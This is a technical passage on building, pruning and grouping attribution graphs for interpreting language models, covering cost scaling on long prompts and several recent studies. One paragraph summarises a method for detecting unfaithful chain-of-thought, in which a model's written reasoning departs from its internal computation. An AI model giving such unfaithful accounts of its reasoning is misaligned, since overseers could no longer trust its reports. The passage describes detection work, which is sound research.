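| $h$ | 0 | +5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The absolute inputs to "Los" add up to 5 and those to "Angeles" add up to 10, so feature $f$ has shares of 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.45. Its edge to the joint target is 0, while the other two edges are 2 and 2.5. Feature $f$ therefore disappears from the graph, although it has the most influence on the individual tokens. An edge of 0 is correct for the sum of the two logits, but that sum is a poor summary of how the model produced this answer.

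"Angeles" also counts for more than "Los" in the joint target, even though their weights are equal, because it receives twice as much input in absolute terms. That is why $h$, which affects only "Angeles", rises from 0.25 to 0.56.

This kind of cancellation can happen only when one node has direct edges to both tokens. If $f$ acted through two intermediate features, one at each answer position, those features would have their own edges to the joint target, and $f$ would keep its influence through them. The nodes most at risk are those at prompt positions, when attention carries their output directly to several answer positions.

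*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces from a joint target at a single position, the sum of the five highest logits. It uses MLP neurons in place of transcoder features and keeps a neuron only if its contribution exceeds 0.5% of that sum. The contribution score covers all paths to the output, so indirect effects can cancel too. For each neuron it keeps, *ADAG* then records a separate signed contribution to each of the five logits.

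These separate records are useful because Arora and colleagues often found neurons with similar inputs but opposite effects on the output, and they designed their grouping method to keep such neurons apart. But a neuron whose own effects cancelled in the sum would have dropped out before grouping.

### The log-probability of the whole answer

A natural choice of joint target is the log-probability of the answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

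$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_m,$$

where $p_m$ is the probability of answer token $m$ given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this target to measure how much each input token contributed to a generated answer. It attributes directly to input tokens, without a graph of features in between.

The log-probability isn't linear in the logits, so a graph traced from it describes only small changes. For one token $y$ with logit $z_y$, the trace starts from the gradient

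$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \log p_y = \mathbf{u}_y - \sum_k p_k\, \mathbf{u}_k.$$

This resembles a centred logit, but the vector subtracted is the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors. The edges into this target add up to $\log p_y + H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, rather than to $\log p_y$.

The weighting has a large effect on tokens that the model is already sure of. If a feature changes only the logit of the answer token, its edge to the log-probability is its edge to the logit times $1-p_y$. Suppose removing the feature lowers that logit by 2.0:

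| Probability before removal | Factor $1-p_y$ | Change in log-probability predicted from the edge | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.35 | −0.70 | −1.17 |
| 99.2% | 0.008 | −0.016 | −0.050 |

The edge understates the change by about 40% in one case and by a factor of three in the other. The near-certain token also contributes almost nothing to the joint target, which makes sense if the aim is to explain why the whole answer was likely. But once the model has produced "Los", it may give "Angeles" a probability close to 1, and a graph traced from the log-probability would then show little of how it arrived at the second word. A weighted sum of centred logits avoids this problem.

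### What each extra target costs

Most of the compute for a graph goes to the backward passes, one for each active feature. The edges they produce don't depend on the target, so adding an output node to the same graph takes only one more pass.

Take a prompt of 100 tokens, an answer of 5 tokens and 235 active features per position. The graph for the first answer token covers 100 positions and the graph for the last covers 104. Computing every edge would require:

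| Method | Backward passes |
|---|---|
| Five separate graphs, each from scratch | 235 × (100 + 101 + 102 + 103 + 104) + 5 = 119,855 |
| One graph with five target nodes | 235 × 104 + 5 = 24,445 |
| One graph with a joint target | 235 × 104 + 1 = 24,441 |

The graph with five targets needs only four more passes than the graph with a joint target, so saving compute isn't a good reason to combine the logits. Five separate graphs take almost five times as much compute, but only because they recompute the same edges. If the software accepts targets at only one position, an analyst can store the feature edges from the longest input and reuse them for the other targets.

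These counts are for complete graphs. On long prompts, the software often computes inputs only for the most influential nodes, so the choice of target affects which nodes it traces. If a feature's effects cancel in a joint target, the software may never trace what activated that feature.

### A rhyming couplet traced from two words

An example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows what a second target can add. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model chose the rhyming word only when it reached the end of the second line, or earlier.

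The researchers first traced back from "rabbit" and found an important part of the graph at the newline token before the second line. They had expected improvisation, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the last moment. Features active at "it" represent the sound to rhyme with and activate features at the newline for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then activate features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit".

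This graph shows that the model represented the rhyme early, but it does not show whether the plan affected the words in between. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built another graph, starting from the intermediate word "like". It contains the same "rabbit" features at the newline, and these promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". The plan for the last word thus helped produce an earlier word that leads up to it.

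Several interventions support this reading:

- Suppressing the planned words or the rhyme at the newline, or injecting others, strongly changed the probabilities of the last word.
- Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green" worked only at the newline. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
- Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the intermediate words to ones that lead up to "habit".
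- When the model wrote the whole second line again after an intervention, it restructured the line to reach the new word. Across a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word in 70% of cases.

It is important that the model rewrites the whole line in this test. If the experimenter keeps "His hunger was like a starving" fixed, an intervention at the newline can change only the last word, and the experimenter can't see how it would affect the earlier words.

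The 70% figure measures how the lines ended, so it is evidence that the planned word influenced the ending. The evidence that the word also influenced the rest of the line comes from the graph for "like" and from the changes in wording, and is harder to quantify. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in some of the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

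### The same method on other models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* repeats the couplet study on the open Qwen-3 models and distinguishes two kinds of planning that are easy to confuse in a graph for the last word. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to write a particular later word, and in backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that later word.

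The study traced back from the rhyming word in up to 100 couplets per model. In the larger models, it found rhyme features at the end of the first line that influence the rhyme in the second, much as in Claude. The experimenters then suppressed those features and strengthened the ones for a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. Even without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme only about 60% of the time.

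The intervention changed the intermediate words, but the new words didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original ones. With the intervention still on, the models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either set of words. So Qwen-3 showed forward planning with little sign of backward planning. A graph traced only from the rhyming word could look similar with or without backward planning, so to distinguish the two, the experimenter has to make the intermediate words targets too or test them directly.

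The graph for the first token of an answer can sometimes reveal a plan for the second. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an accountant". The graph for "an" contains features for "accountant", because the noun determines the article. Removing these features made the model less likely to write "an", and multiplying their activations by five helped on examples where it had wrongly written "a". Both effects became much weaker when the experimenters froze all other features, so the planning features seem to act mainly through other features that determine the article.

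A feature related to a later word may be active because it helps predict the next word, not because the model is planning the later one. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a prompt in which a highway begins to follow "the North", which the model Gemma-2-2B completes with "Fork". River features are active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and further sampling produces "Fork of the Flathead River". The paper suggests that the model was planning the river's name. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the model might need river features just to predict "Fork". Tracing from "River" as well would show whether the features active before "Fork" also influence the later word. Suppressing those features and sampling the whole phrase again would be a stronger test.

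Other recent methods cover several tokens of text but still trace from one position. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) builds its graph for one fixed logit and then adds up the attributions by token position. Generated tokens appear as nodes in this graph, but the graph doesn't explain how the model produced each one.

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) build one graph for each sentence of a model's written reasoning. They first discard tokens that the model predicted with little uncertainty. For each remaining token, they substitute an alternative, have the model regenerate the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. They select the tokens that matter most and trace back from the rightmost one, using the other selected positions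 only as sources. This keeps the graph small, but if an earlier selected token depended on something that the rightmost one didn't, the graph will miss it. Their selection method could also set the weights $w_m$ in a graph with several targets.

### Choosing between the three

One graph with separate target nodes is the best default for a short answer. It takes almost the same compute as a joint target and keeps the signed effect on every token, and the analyst can compute a joint target's edges from it later. The tokens that determine the answer's substance should have most of the weight, and format tokens should have a weight of zero. If 20 tokens have equal weights and only one determines the substance, a feature with an influence of 0.6 on that token and none on the others has an average influence of 0.03, so pruning may remove it.

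Separate graphs are better when the tokens need separate explanations, as with "like" and "rabbit". Each graph is pruned separately, so a mechanism that matters for only one token doesn't compete with the mechanisms for the others. Two or three well-chosen tokens are often enough. Later tokens may also depend heavily on answer tokens already in the input. Input tokens have no incoming edges, so tracing those paths back to the prompt takes a further step.

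A joint target is suitable when the quantity of interest really is a total, such as the log-probability of a whole answer. Before relying on it, the analyst should compute the edges to the separate tokens and check each source for cancellation. With positive weights, a simple measure is

$$\kappa_s = \frac{\left|\sum_m w_m A_{s\to m}\right|}{\sum_m w_m \left|A_{s\to m}\right|}.$$

A value of 1 means all the direct effects have the same sign, and 0 means they cancel completely. In the "Los Angeles" example, $f$ has a value of 0 and $g$ has a value of 1. If sources with large edges have low values, the separate targets will give a more useful graph.

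Even with a joint target, one graph can compare two different answers only at the first token where they differ, because after that token the model has different inputs for each answer. "Los Angeles" and "Los Alamos" share their first word, so the analyst can trace the difference between the logits of the tokens that follow "Los", provided those tokens differ. For "Los Angeles" and "San Diego", the analyst has to compare the answers at the first word. Tracing the tokens after the answers diverge requires a separate run and graph for each answer.

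## Estimating and limiting graph size and compute on long prompts

Adding an output token to a graph takes only one more backward pass, but lengthening the prompt increases the compute needed for the whole graph, because there are more active features and the backward pass for each one covers more positions. At a few thousand tokens, the complete graph for a large dictionary no longer fits in the memory of a single GPU. Analysts therefore compute only part of the graph, and how they choose that part affects which mechanisms they can find.

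### How the graph grows

Let $K$ be the average number of active features per position and $N$ the number of tokens in the input, including any text the model has already generated. The graph has $KN$ feature nodes, so a matrix with one entry for every ordered pair of them has $(KN)^2$ entries. With the 235 active features per position that Ameisen and colleagues report for their largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary, the sizes are:

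| Tokens | Feature nodes | Matrix entries | Memory at 32 bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,700 | 22 million | 88 MB |
| 200 | 47,000 | 2.2 billion | 8.8 GB |
| 2,000 | 470,000 | 221 billion | 884 GB |

Many of these entries are always zero, because an edge runs only from an earlier layer to a later one, and never to an earlier position. If every layer has about the same number of active features, roughly a quarter of the entries can be non-zero. Storing only those would reduce 884 GB to about 221 GB, but ten times as many tokens would still need a hundred times as much memory. Sparser attention would remove some edges between positions but leave the number of nodes unchanged.

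Graph size also depends on the dictionary. The largest one for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model averages 88 active features per position. At that rate, a 2,000-token prompt would have 176,000 feature nodes and a matrix of 124 GB. An analyst can find the exact number of feature nodes for any prompt by running the model once and counting the active features, before running any backward passes.

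### How the compute grows

Ameisen and colleagues describe the compute needed for a graph as linear in the number of active features. This is correct for a given prompt, where doubling the number of active features doubles the number of backward passes without changing their size. A longer prompt also makes each pass bigger, so total compute grows faster than the number of features.

A backward pass has two main costs. Passing the gradient through the OV maps takes a fixed amount of work per position, so this part grows with $N$. Applying the attention patterns takes work for every pair of positions, so this part grows with $N^2$. For $KN$ passes, the total is

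$$C(N) \approx KN\,(\alpha N + \beta N^2) = \alpha K N^2 + \beta K N^3,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the model. Total compute therefore grows at least with the square of the prompt length, and approaches the cube once attention dominates.

For a prompt of $N$ tokens, the OV maps in a layer of width $d$ take about $2d^2$ multiplications per position, and applying the attention patterns takes about $Nd$. The MLP layers add nothing, because the gradient stops at their outputs. The two costs are about equal at $N = 2d$, which is 4,000 tokens for a model of width 2,000. For that model, going from 20 tokens to 200 multiplies the compute by about 105, and going to 2,000 multiplies it by about 15,000.

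This gives a simple way to estimate run time. If a complete graph for 100 tokens takes 2 minutes, one for 1,000 tokens will take at least about 200 minutes on the same hardware. The estimate is less reliable when the first measurement comes from a very short prompt, because a mostly idle GPU can do extra work in little additional time.

By the same arithmetic, removing half of the prompt's tokens removes at least three quarters of the compute. The analyst should check that the model gives the target token about the same probability on the shorter prompt. Even then, the model may reach the answer in a different way.

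Keeping only the most recent tokens is a risky way to shorten a prompt. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced what activated them in documents of up to 128 tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In the lowest layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position than the target more than half the time.

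### Computing the most important part first

Most nodes in a complete graph have so little influence that pruning will remove them. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues avoid computing the inputs of most of these nodes with an adaptive algorithm:

1. Run a backward pass from each target node to get its incoming edges.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, treating nodes whose inputs are still unknown as error nodes.
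3. Take the $k$ unexplored features with the most estimated influence and run a backward pass from each.
4. Add their incoming edges to the graph and update the estimates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the number of explored nodes reaches a set budget.

The updates matter because a feature that looks minor at first may feed several important ones. Suppose the target gets 0.5 of its input from feature $a$, 0.3 from $b$ and 0.2 from $c$. With $k=1$, the algorithm explores $a$ and finds that $a$ gets 0.6 of its input from $c$, 0.3 from a new feature $d$ and 0.1 from an error node. It then explores $c$, which gets all its input from one token. The estimated influences develop like this:

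| Node | After the target | After $a$ | After $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $b$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $c$ | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $d$ | – | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Error node | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Token | – | – | 0.50 |

Feature $c$ initially ranks last but moves above $b$ once the algorithm has found $c$'s path through $a$. Exploring more nodes can raise an estimate but never lower it, since it only adds paths. The algorithm can't detect a feature that acts entirely through unexplored nodes until it reaches one of them.

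If the budget runs out after $c$, the graph still bounds the replacement score. Of the target's influence, 0.50 traces back to a token, 0.05 comes from an error node, and the remaining 0.45 stops at the unexplored features $b$ and $d$, so the complete graph's replacement score must be between 0.50 and 0.95. A wide range means the budget was too small to determine how much the features could explain.

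The choice of $k$ is a tradeoff between accuracy and speed. A larger $k$ lets the GPU run more passes at once, but the ranking is updated less often, so some passes may go to features that a newer ranking would have placed lower.

With a fixed budget of $M$ features, the number of passes no longer depends on the prompt's length, though the compute per pass still does. Exploring 7,500 of 470,000 features takes about 63 times fewer passes than computing the complete graph. The memory saving depends on which edges the software stores. Edges from all 470,000 features into the 7,500 explored ones take 14 GB, while edges among the explored features alone take 225 MB.

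An earlier algorithm by Dunefsky and colleagues ranks whole paths instead. At each step it extends every path by one edge in all possible ways and keeps only the paths with the highest attributions. At the end it merges the remaining paths into a graph. If a feature reaches the target through 50 paths that each carry 1% of the effect, this search may discard all 50, although together they carry half. Ameisen and colleagues' influence score adds the paths up before ranking, which suits long prompts better.

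*DifFRACT* (2026) uses a similar adaptive search on an image-generating diffusion model, but also discards any edge below a fixed size as soon as the search finds it. Its graphs for image positions still have a median of 10,356 nodes. Merging the nodes for the same feature at different positions reduces the node count about tenfold, but can hide effects that cancel between positions. Turn-averaged features avoid creating a node for every token.

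### Pruning a finished graph

Even an adaptive graph is usually too big to read, so the software prunes it. Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes first and then edges. They sort the nodes by influence, from highest to lowest, and keep the top $m$ nodes for the largest $m$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} I_i}{\sum_{i} I_i} \le 0.80,$$

where $I_i$ is the influence of the $i$-th node in the sorted list. The software then normalises the remaining edges again and gives each one the score

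$$E_{s\to t} = A_{t,s}\, I_t,$$

which is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$ times $t$'s own influence. For an output node, $I_t$ is the token's probability. The software keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

Ameisen and colleagues call both thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. They warn that the percentages correspond only very roughly to the influence that remains, partly because the sum in the denominator counts a path once for every node on it. Keeping 80% of the sum therefore isn't the same as keeping 80% of the paths.

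With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes, because keeping one node in ten keeps only about one pair in a hundred. Edge pruning then cuts the number of edges by another factor of five.

For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues published the graph at four node thresholds. The completeness scores count pruned nodes as errors:

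| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04. Removing the next 82 nodes lowers it by 0.13, and removing another 28 lowers it by 0.12. The last step loses about ten times as much completeness per node as the first. For this prompt, 137 nodes looks like a good compromise if the analyst has time to read them, because the default graph is smaller but 0.13 less complete.

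Ameisen and colleagues point out that the reductions depend on prompt length, so these figures don't transfer directly to a long document. If a graph with 470,000 feature nodes did shrink tenfold, it would still have 47,000. Lowering the threshold until 200 nodes remain would make the graph readable, but those 200 nodes may not explain much. The analyst should report the completeness score along with the node count, counting pruned and unexplored nodes as errors. Calculating the score only from the edges left after pruning would be misleading, because normalising them again makes the remaining inputs add up to 1.

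The influence calculation can become a bottleneck too. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode inverts the matrix $I-A$, which for $M$ nodes takes on the order of $M^3$ operations. Pruning needs only the influence on the targets, so a cheaper method is available. If the row vector $\mathbf{w}$ contains the weights of the target nodes, the influences are

$$\mathbf{w}A + \mathbf{w}A^2 + \mathbf{w}A^3 + \cdots,$$

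and the software can get each term by multiplying the previous one by $A$. Each multiplication takes about $M^2$ operations, and the series ends after as many terms as the longest path has edges. For 47,000 nodes and 20 terms, this takes about 44 billion operations, compared with about 100 trillion for the inverse.

### Small contributions from many positions

Both the budget and the pruning threshold favour nodes with a lot of individual influence. Long prompts often contain information that is spread across many positions, such as a document's language, tone or legal style. A feature for legal language may be active at a thousand positions and affect the answer only slightly from each.

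Suppose a target gets half its input from ten strong nodes with a share of 0.05 each. The other half comes from one legal-language feature that is active at 1,000 positions, with a share of 0.0005 at each. Ignoring anything further upstream, four ways of limiting the graph give these results:

| Method | Strong nodes kept | Legal-language nodes kept | Share of input kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning at 80% | 10 | 600 | 0.80 |
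| Budget of 100 nodes | 10 | 90 | 0.545 |
| Minimum share of 0.005 per node | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Adding up positions, then a budget of 100 | 10 | 1 combined node | 1.00 |

Pruning at 80% keeps most of the legal-language nodes but produces a graph with 610 nodes, nearly all of them repetitions. The choice of which 400 legal-language nodes to remove is arbitrary, because they are all equally influential. The minimum-share cutoff removes the legal-language feature completely, even though the feature supplies ten times as much of the input as any strong node. A reader of the resulting graph would conclude that ten specific places in the document produced the answer.

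Raising the node budget helps only slowly here. Each extra node recovers 0.0005 of the input, so getting from 0.545 to 0.80 takes another 510 nodes. A better test is to sum each feature's contributions over all positions before applying any cutoff. This takes almost no extra compute, because the backward pass from the target has already computed the target's edges from every active feature, including the weak ones. If a feature ranks high in the totals but has no node in the finished graph, the cutoff has removed something important.

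The totals should include both the signed sum and the sum of absolute values, because a feature's effects can cancel across positions, as they can across answer tokens.

This test covers only direct edges to the target. A feature can also spread its effect over many intermediate nodes, most of which remain unexplored when the budget is small. Rerunning the prompt with twice the budget helps check for this. If the leading features and the bounds on the replacement score barely change, the missing part probably doesn't matter much. If the unexplored influence stays high, the explanation may be spread over too many nodes to list.

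### Memory and node limits in circuit-tracer

Hanna and colleagues built a node limit into *circuit-tracer* because long inputs slow attribution and eventually make the edge matrix too large. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and up to 40 GB for larger models. The 2-billion-parameter model runs on a free Google Colab GPU.

Transcoders are often much larger than the model they belong to. By default, the library keeps their decoder weights on disk and loads them to the GPU only when needed, so a model with transcoders uses about as much GPU memory as the model alone. The library is designed for models that fit on a single GPU. An alternative backend supports more models but is slower, and the version in the paper can't offload the model during attribution.

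The documentation by Hanna and colleagues for version 0.5.0 lists the settings below. The package comes from a fork of the project, so the defaults in the main repository may differ.

| Setting | Default | What it controls | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| `batch_size` | 256 | Backward passes run at the same time | None |
| `offload` | None | Moving data to ordinary memory or disk | None |
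| `dtype` | The model's own | Numerical precision | Small rounding differences |
| `max_feature_nodes` | 7,500 | Number of feature nodes | Can omit features |
| `node_threshold` | 0.8 | Node pruning | Removes nodes |
| `edge_threshold` | 0.98 | Edge pruning | Removes edges |

When a prompt needs more memory than is available, reducing the batch size or turning on offloading is a better first step than lowering the node limit, because those two changes only make the run slower. Batch size matters more as prompts get longer. For a model of width 2,000, the gradient at one layer for a batch of 256 passes takes about 41 MB at 20 tokens and 4.1 GB at 2,000 tokens, at 32 bits per number. A batch of 32 would reduce the larger figure to about 0.5 GB.

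With 235 active features per position, the default limit of 7,500 nodes covers every feature only up to 31 tokens. It covers 16% of the features at 200 tokens and 1.6% at 2,000 tokens. Most of the omitted features may well be irrelevant, but comparing a long prompt's graph made with the default settings to a complete graph of a short prompt can mislead, because a difference between the two may come from the limit and not from the model.

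### Graphs built from neurons

The graph can instead use the model's own MLP neurons as nodes, as *ADAG* does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this works better than researchers had assumed. Neurons require no dictionary to train or load, and they reproduce each MLP layer exactly, so the graph needs no error nodes for what a dictionary fails to reconstruct.

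A long prompt has too many candidate neurons to compute the incoming edges of each. A model with 32 layers of 14,000 neurons has 448,000 at every position, or 896 million for a prompt of 2,000 tokens. Counting only the active neurons doesn't reduce this number much, because neuron activations are often non-zero.

Arora and colleagues get around this by scoring all the neurons before they compute any edges. Their method, RelP, freezes the model's nonlinear operations at their values on the prompt, including those inside the MLP layers. It then runs a single backward pass from the target and multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient:

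$$\text{score}(v) = a_v\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial a_v}.$$

Here $a_v$ is the neuron's activation and $T$ is the target. Unlike an edge, the score covers all paths to the target, because the gradient also passes through later MLP layers. At 32 bits each, the scores for 896 million neurons would take 3.6 GB. The software then computes edges only for the neurons with the highest scores. Integrated gradients, a common alternative that averages gradients over several versions of the input, needed 10 backward passes in the same experiments.

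Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement, using short sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", followed by "have" or "has". They kept the highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to keep nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Using the neurons' activations inside the MLP instead of the MLP's output made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

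The set of edges was less compact. The researchers needed about 100,000 edges to preserve over 80% of that preference, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges per example.

They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They applied the same 0.5% threshold as in *ADAG* and excluded 12 neurons by hand, which left 257. From these they picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found with transcoders in Claude. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer.

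Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features were substantially better than neurons at combining accurate reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. But Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by activation, and Arora and colleagues object that they never tried selecting them by their effect on the output. The two results are compatible, since a few hundred neurons can be enough to control an answer even if many of them are hard to understand individually. Arora and colleagues say that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

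If all contributions are positive, at most 200 neurons per layer can exceed the 0.5% threshold, however long the prompt is. Negative contributions weaken this limit, but the graph still tends to stay small. The threshold's serious drawback on long prompts is that it excludes neurons with small contributions at many positions, such as 0.05% at each of a thousand positions, as in the legal-language example. The agreement sentences are too short to show how often this happens.

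Scoring first and computing edges later also works with transcoder features, so a long prompt alone isn't a reason to switch to neurons. Saving memory is a better reason, particularly for models without a published transcoder. Arora and colleagues have since repeated their *ADAG* analyses on Qwen3 32B, which is more than twice the size of the largest model in Hanna and colleagues' paper. Their first implementation ran its gradient calculations one after another, which left much of the GPU unused.

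### Published run times and prompt lengths

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports how long it took to find circuits with cross-layer transcoders on a single Nvidia A40 GPU. Methods that score features with gradients took about 24 hours for 2,000 prompts, or 43 seconds per prompt, when they kept at most 200 features. One of these methods also checks pairs of features near the cutoff, to keep any that matter only in combination. It took about 48 hours when it kept 800 features. Removing features one at a time and measuring the effect took about 200 hours, or 6 minutes per prompt.

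The difference in compute between gradients and removal should grow on longer prompts. Testing every active feature by removal takes a separate run of the model for each feature, so the compute grows quadratically with prompt length, as a complete graph does. Scoring all the features with gradients takes a small, fixed number of passes.

The published prompts are short. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on only 260 short text sequences because, they explain, graphs take a lot of compute to generate. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced in August 2025 that Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can build attribution graphs, had added graphs for Qwen3-4B with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt. Lin expected to raise the limit after adding memory optimisations. His example of a long prompt had 60 tokens, and the site already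 offered a wider, scrollable display for prompts over 16 tokens. *ADAG* (2026) tested neurons on documents of at most 128 tokens, measuring contributions to individual neurons and output tokens without building a full graph for each document.

Neuronpedia's limit at the time was 64 tokens. A prompt of 2,000 tokens is about 31 times as long, and a complete graph for it would need at least 970 times as much compute.

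## Grouping features from many positions after the graph is built

After pruning, each node still represents one feature at one token. A list of eighty nodes at the tokens of a contract's termination clause doesn't directly show whether that clause led to the model's answer. Analysts therefore merge nodes after building the graph. They can combine features that play the same role into a supernode, combine all the nodes in a run of consecutive tokens into a span, or do both.

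### What belongs in a supernode

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes by hand, based on whether they are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on what matters for the prompt. Some features fit their group only loosely, such as one in the "Michael Jordan" supernode that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name. A group like this makes sense for one prompt but may not for another.

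Analysts also want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes with the same sign. Edges of opposite sign can cancel when merged, as they can in a joint target. Mixed signs also weaken experiments, because analysts usually test a supernode by changing all its members together. In a clause such as "shall pay unless the goods are late", features for the obligation might promote the answer "Yes" while features for the exception promote "No". These two groups of features belong in separate supernodes even though they share a span.

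The number of features in a supernode also affects experiments. In the acronym graph, the supernode for a D in first place has six features, while the one for an A in second place has only one. Reversing the sign of that one feature's activation had little effect on the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues had to multiply the activation by −5 to see a clear effect. They attribute this partly to the supernode's size and partly to the fact that it acts through other features.

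### Edges between supernodes

To draw arrows between supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues combine the edges of their members. If $A_{t,s}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$, the arrow from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$ is

$$E_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t\in T} f_t \sum_{s\in S} A_{t,s}}{\sum_{t\in T} f_t},$$

where $f_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside $T$. The formula adds up the sources and takes a weighted average over the targets. Members that get most of their input from their own group count for less.

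Take the surname "Kowalczyk", and assume that the tokeniser splits it into "Kow", "al" and "czyk". One feature at each token belongs to a supernode for the name. Earlier in the text, the word "Kraków" activates a supernode for Poland. With invented shares, the inputs to the name are:

| Member at | From Poland | From its own token | From other members | $f_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kow" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
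| "al" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "czyk" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The arrow from Poland to the name is

$$\frac{1.0\times 0.6 + 0.5\times 0.2 + 0.2\times 0.1}{1.0+0.5+0.2} = \frac{0.72}{1.7} \approx 0.42.$$

A plain average would give 0.30. The weighted figure is higher because the feature at "czyk" gets most of its input from the first two members, which already carry information from Poland. Its small direct share should therefore count less than the share at "Kow", where outside information first enters the name.

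By the same formula, the name's own tokens supply 0.34 of the name's input, and the name itself supplies 0.24. If a diagram leaves out the arrow from a group to itself, the arrows into the name add up to only 0.76.

A longer name has an automatic advantage as a source, because the formula sums its members' contributions, but not as a target, because there it averages over them. If the three members of a name supply 0.05, 0.10 and 0.35 of a logit's input, the arrow from the name to the logit has a weight of 0.50, and a fourth token could only increase it.

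Adding up the members' influence scores would count some paths more than once. Say "al" gets its internal 0.5 from "Kow", and "czyk" gets 0.2 from "Kow" and 0.6 from "al". If the name affects the logit only through the three direct edges, the influences are:

- "czyk": 0.35
- "al": 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.31
- "Kow": 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.275

They add up to 0.935, although only half of the logit's input comes through the name. Counting each path once, at the last member it passes through, gives the correct 0.50.

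Merging can also create loops. A Texas feature in an early layer may activate a capital-city feature, which activates another Texas feature in a later layer. If both Texas features are in one supernode, the arrows form a loop, and the analyst can no longer read the diagram as a sequence of steps. It is safer to calculate influence on the original graph and merge the nodes afterwards.

### Sum, mean or maximum

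To compare spans, an analyst has to reduce each span's contributions to one number. The obvious candidates are the sum, the mean and the maximum, and they can disagree badly. Here are four spans from an imaginary document, with the direct contributions of their tokens to one logit:

| Span | Contributions | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Mean | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph, 40 tokens | 0.03 each | **1.20** | **1.20** | 0.03 | 0.03 |
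| Name, 2 tokens | 0.30 each | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.30** | 0.30 |
| Sentence, 10 tokens | One of 0.50, the rest 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | **0.50** |
| Clause, 10 tokens | +0.45 and −0.45, the rest 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |

The paragraph ranks first by the sum, the name by the mean and the sentence by the maximum. The name ranks above the sentence by the sum and the mean, but below it by the maximum. The clause ranks last by the sum and the mean, but second by the other two measures.

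Only the sum is an effect in the model, since the whole paragraph contributes 1.20 directly to the logit. However, the sum favours long spans and depends on where they begin and end. If the analyst divides the paragraph into four ten-token sentences, each sentence has a sum of 0.30 and ranks below the name.

The mean corrects for length but dilutes the effect of a single decisive token. It also depends on where the span starts and ends, since adding eight irrelevant tokens to the name would lower its mean from 0.30 to 0.06. The maximum identifies the decisive token and isn't affected by irrelevant ones, but it misses effects that build up over many positions. It also still favors long spans somewhat, because they have more chances to contain one large value.

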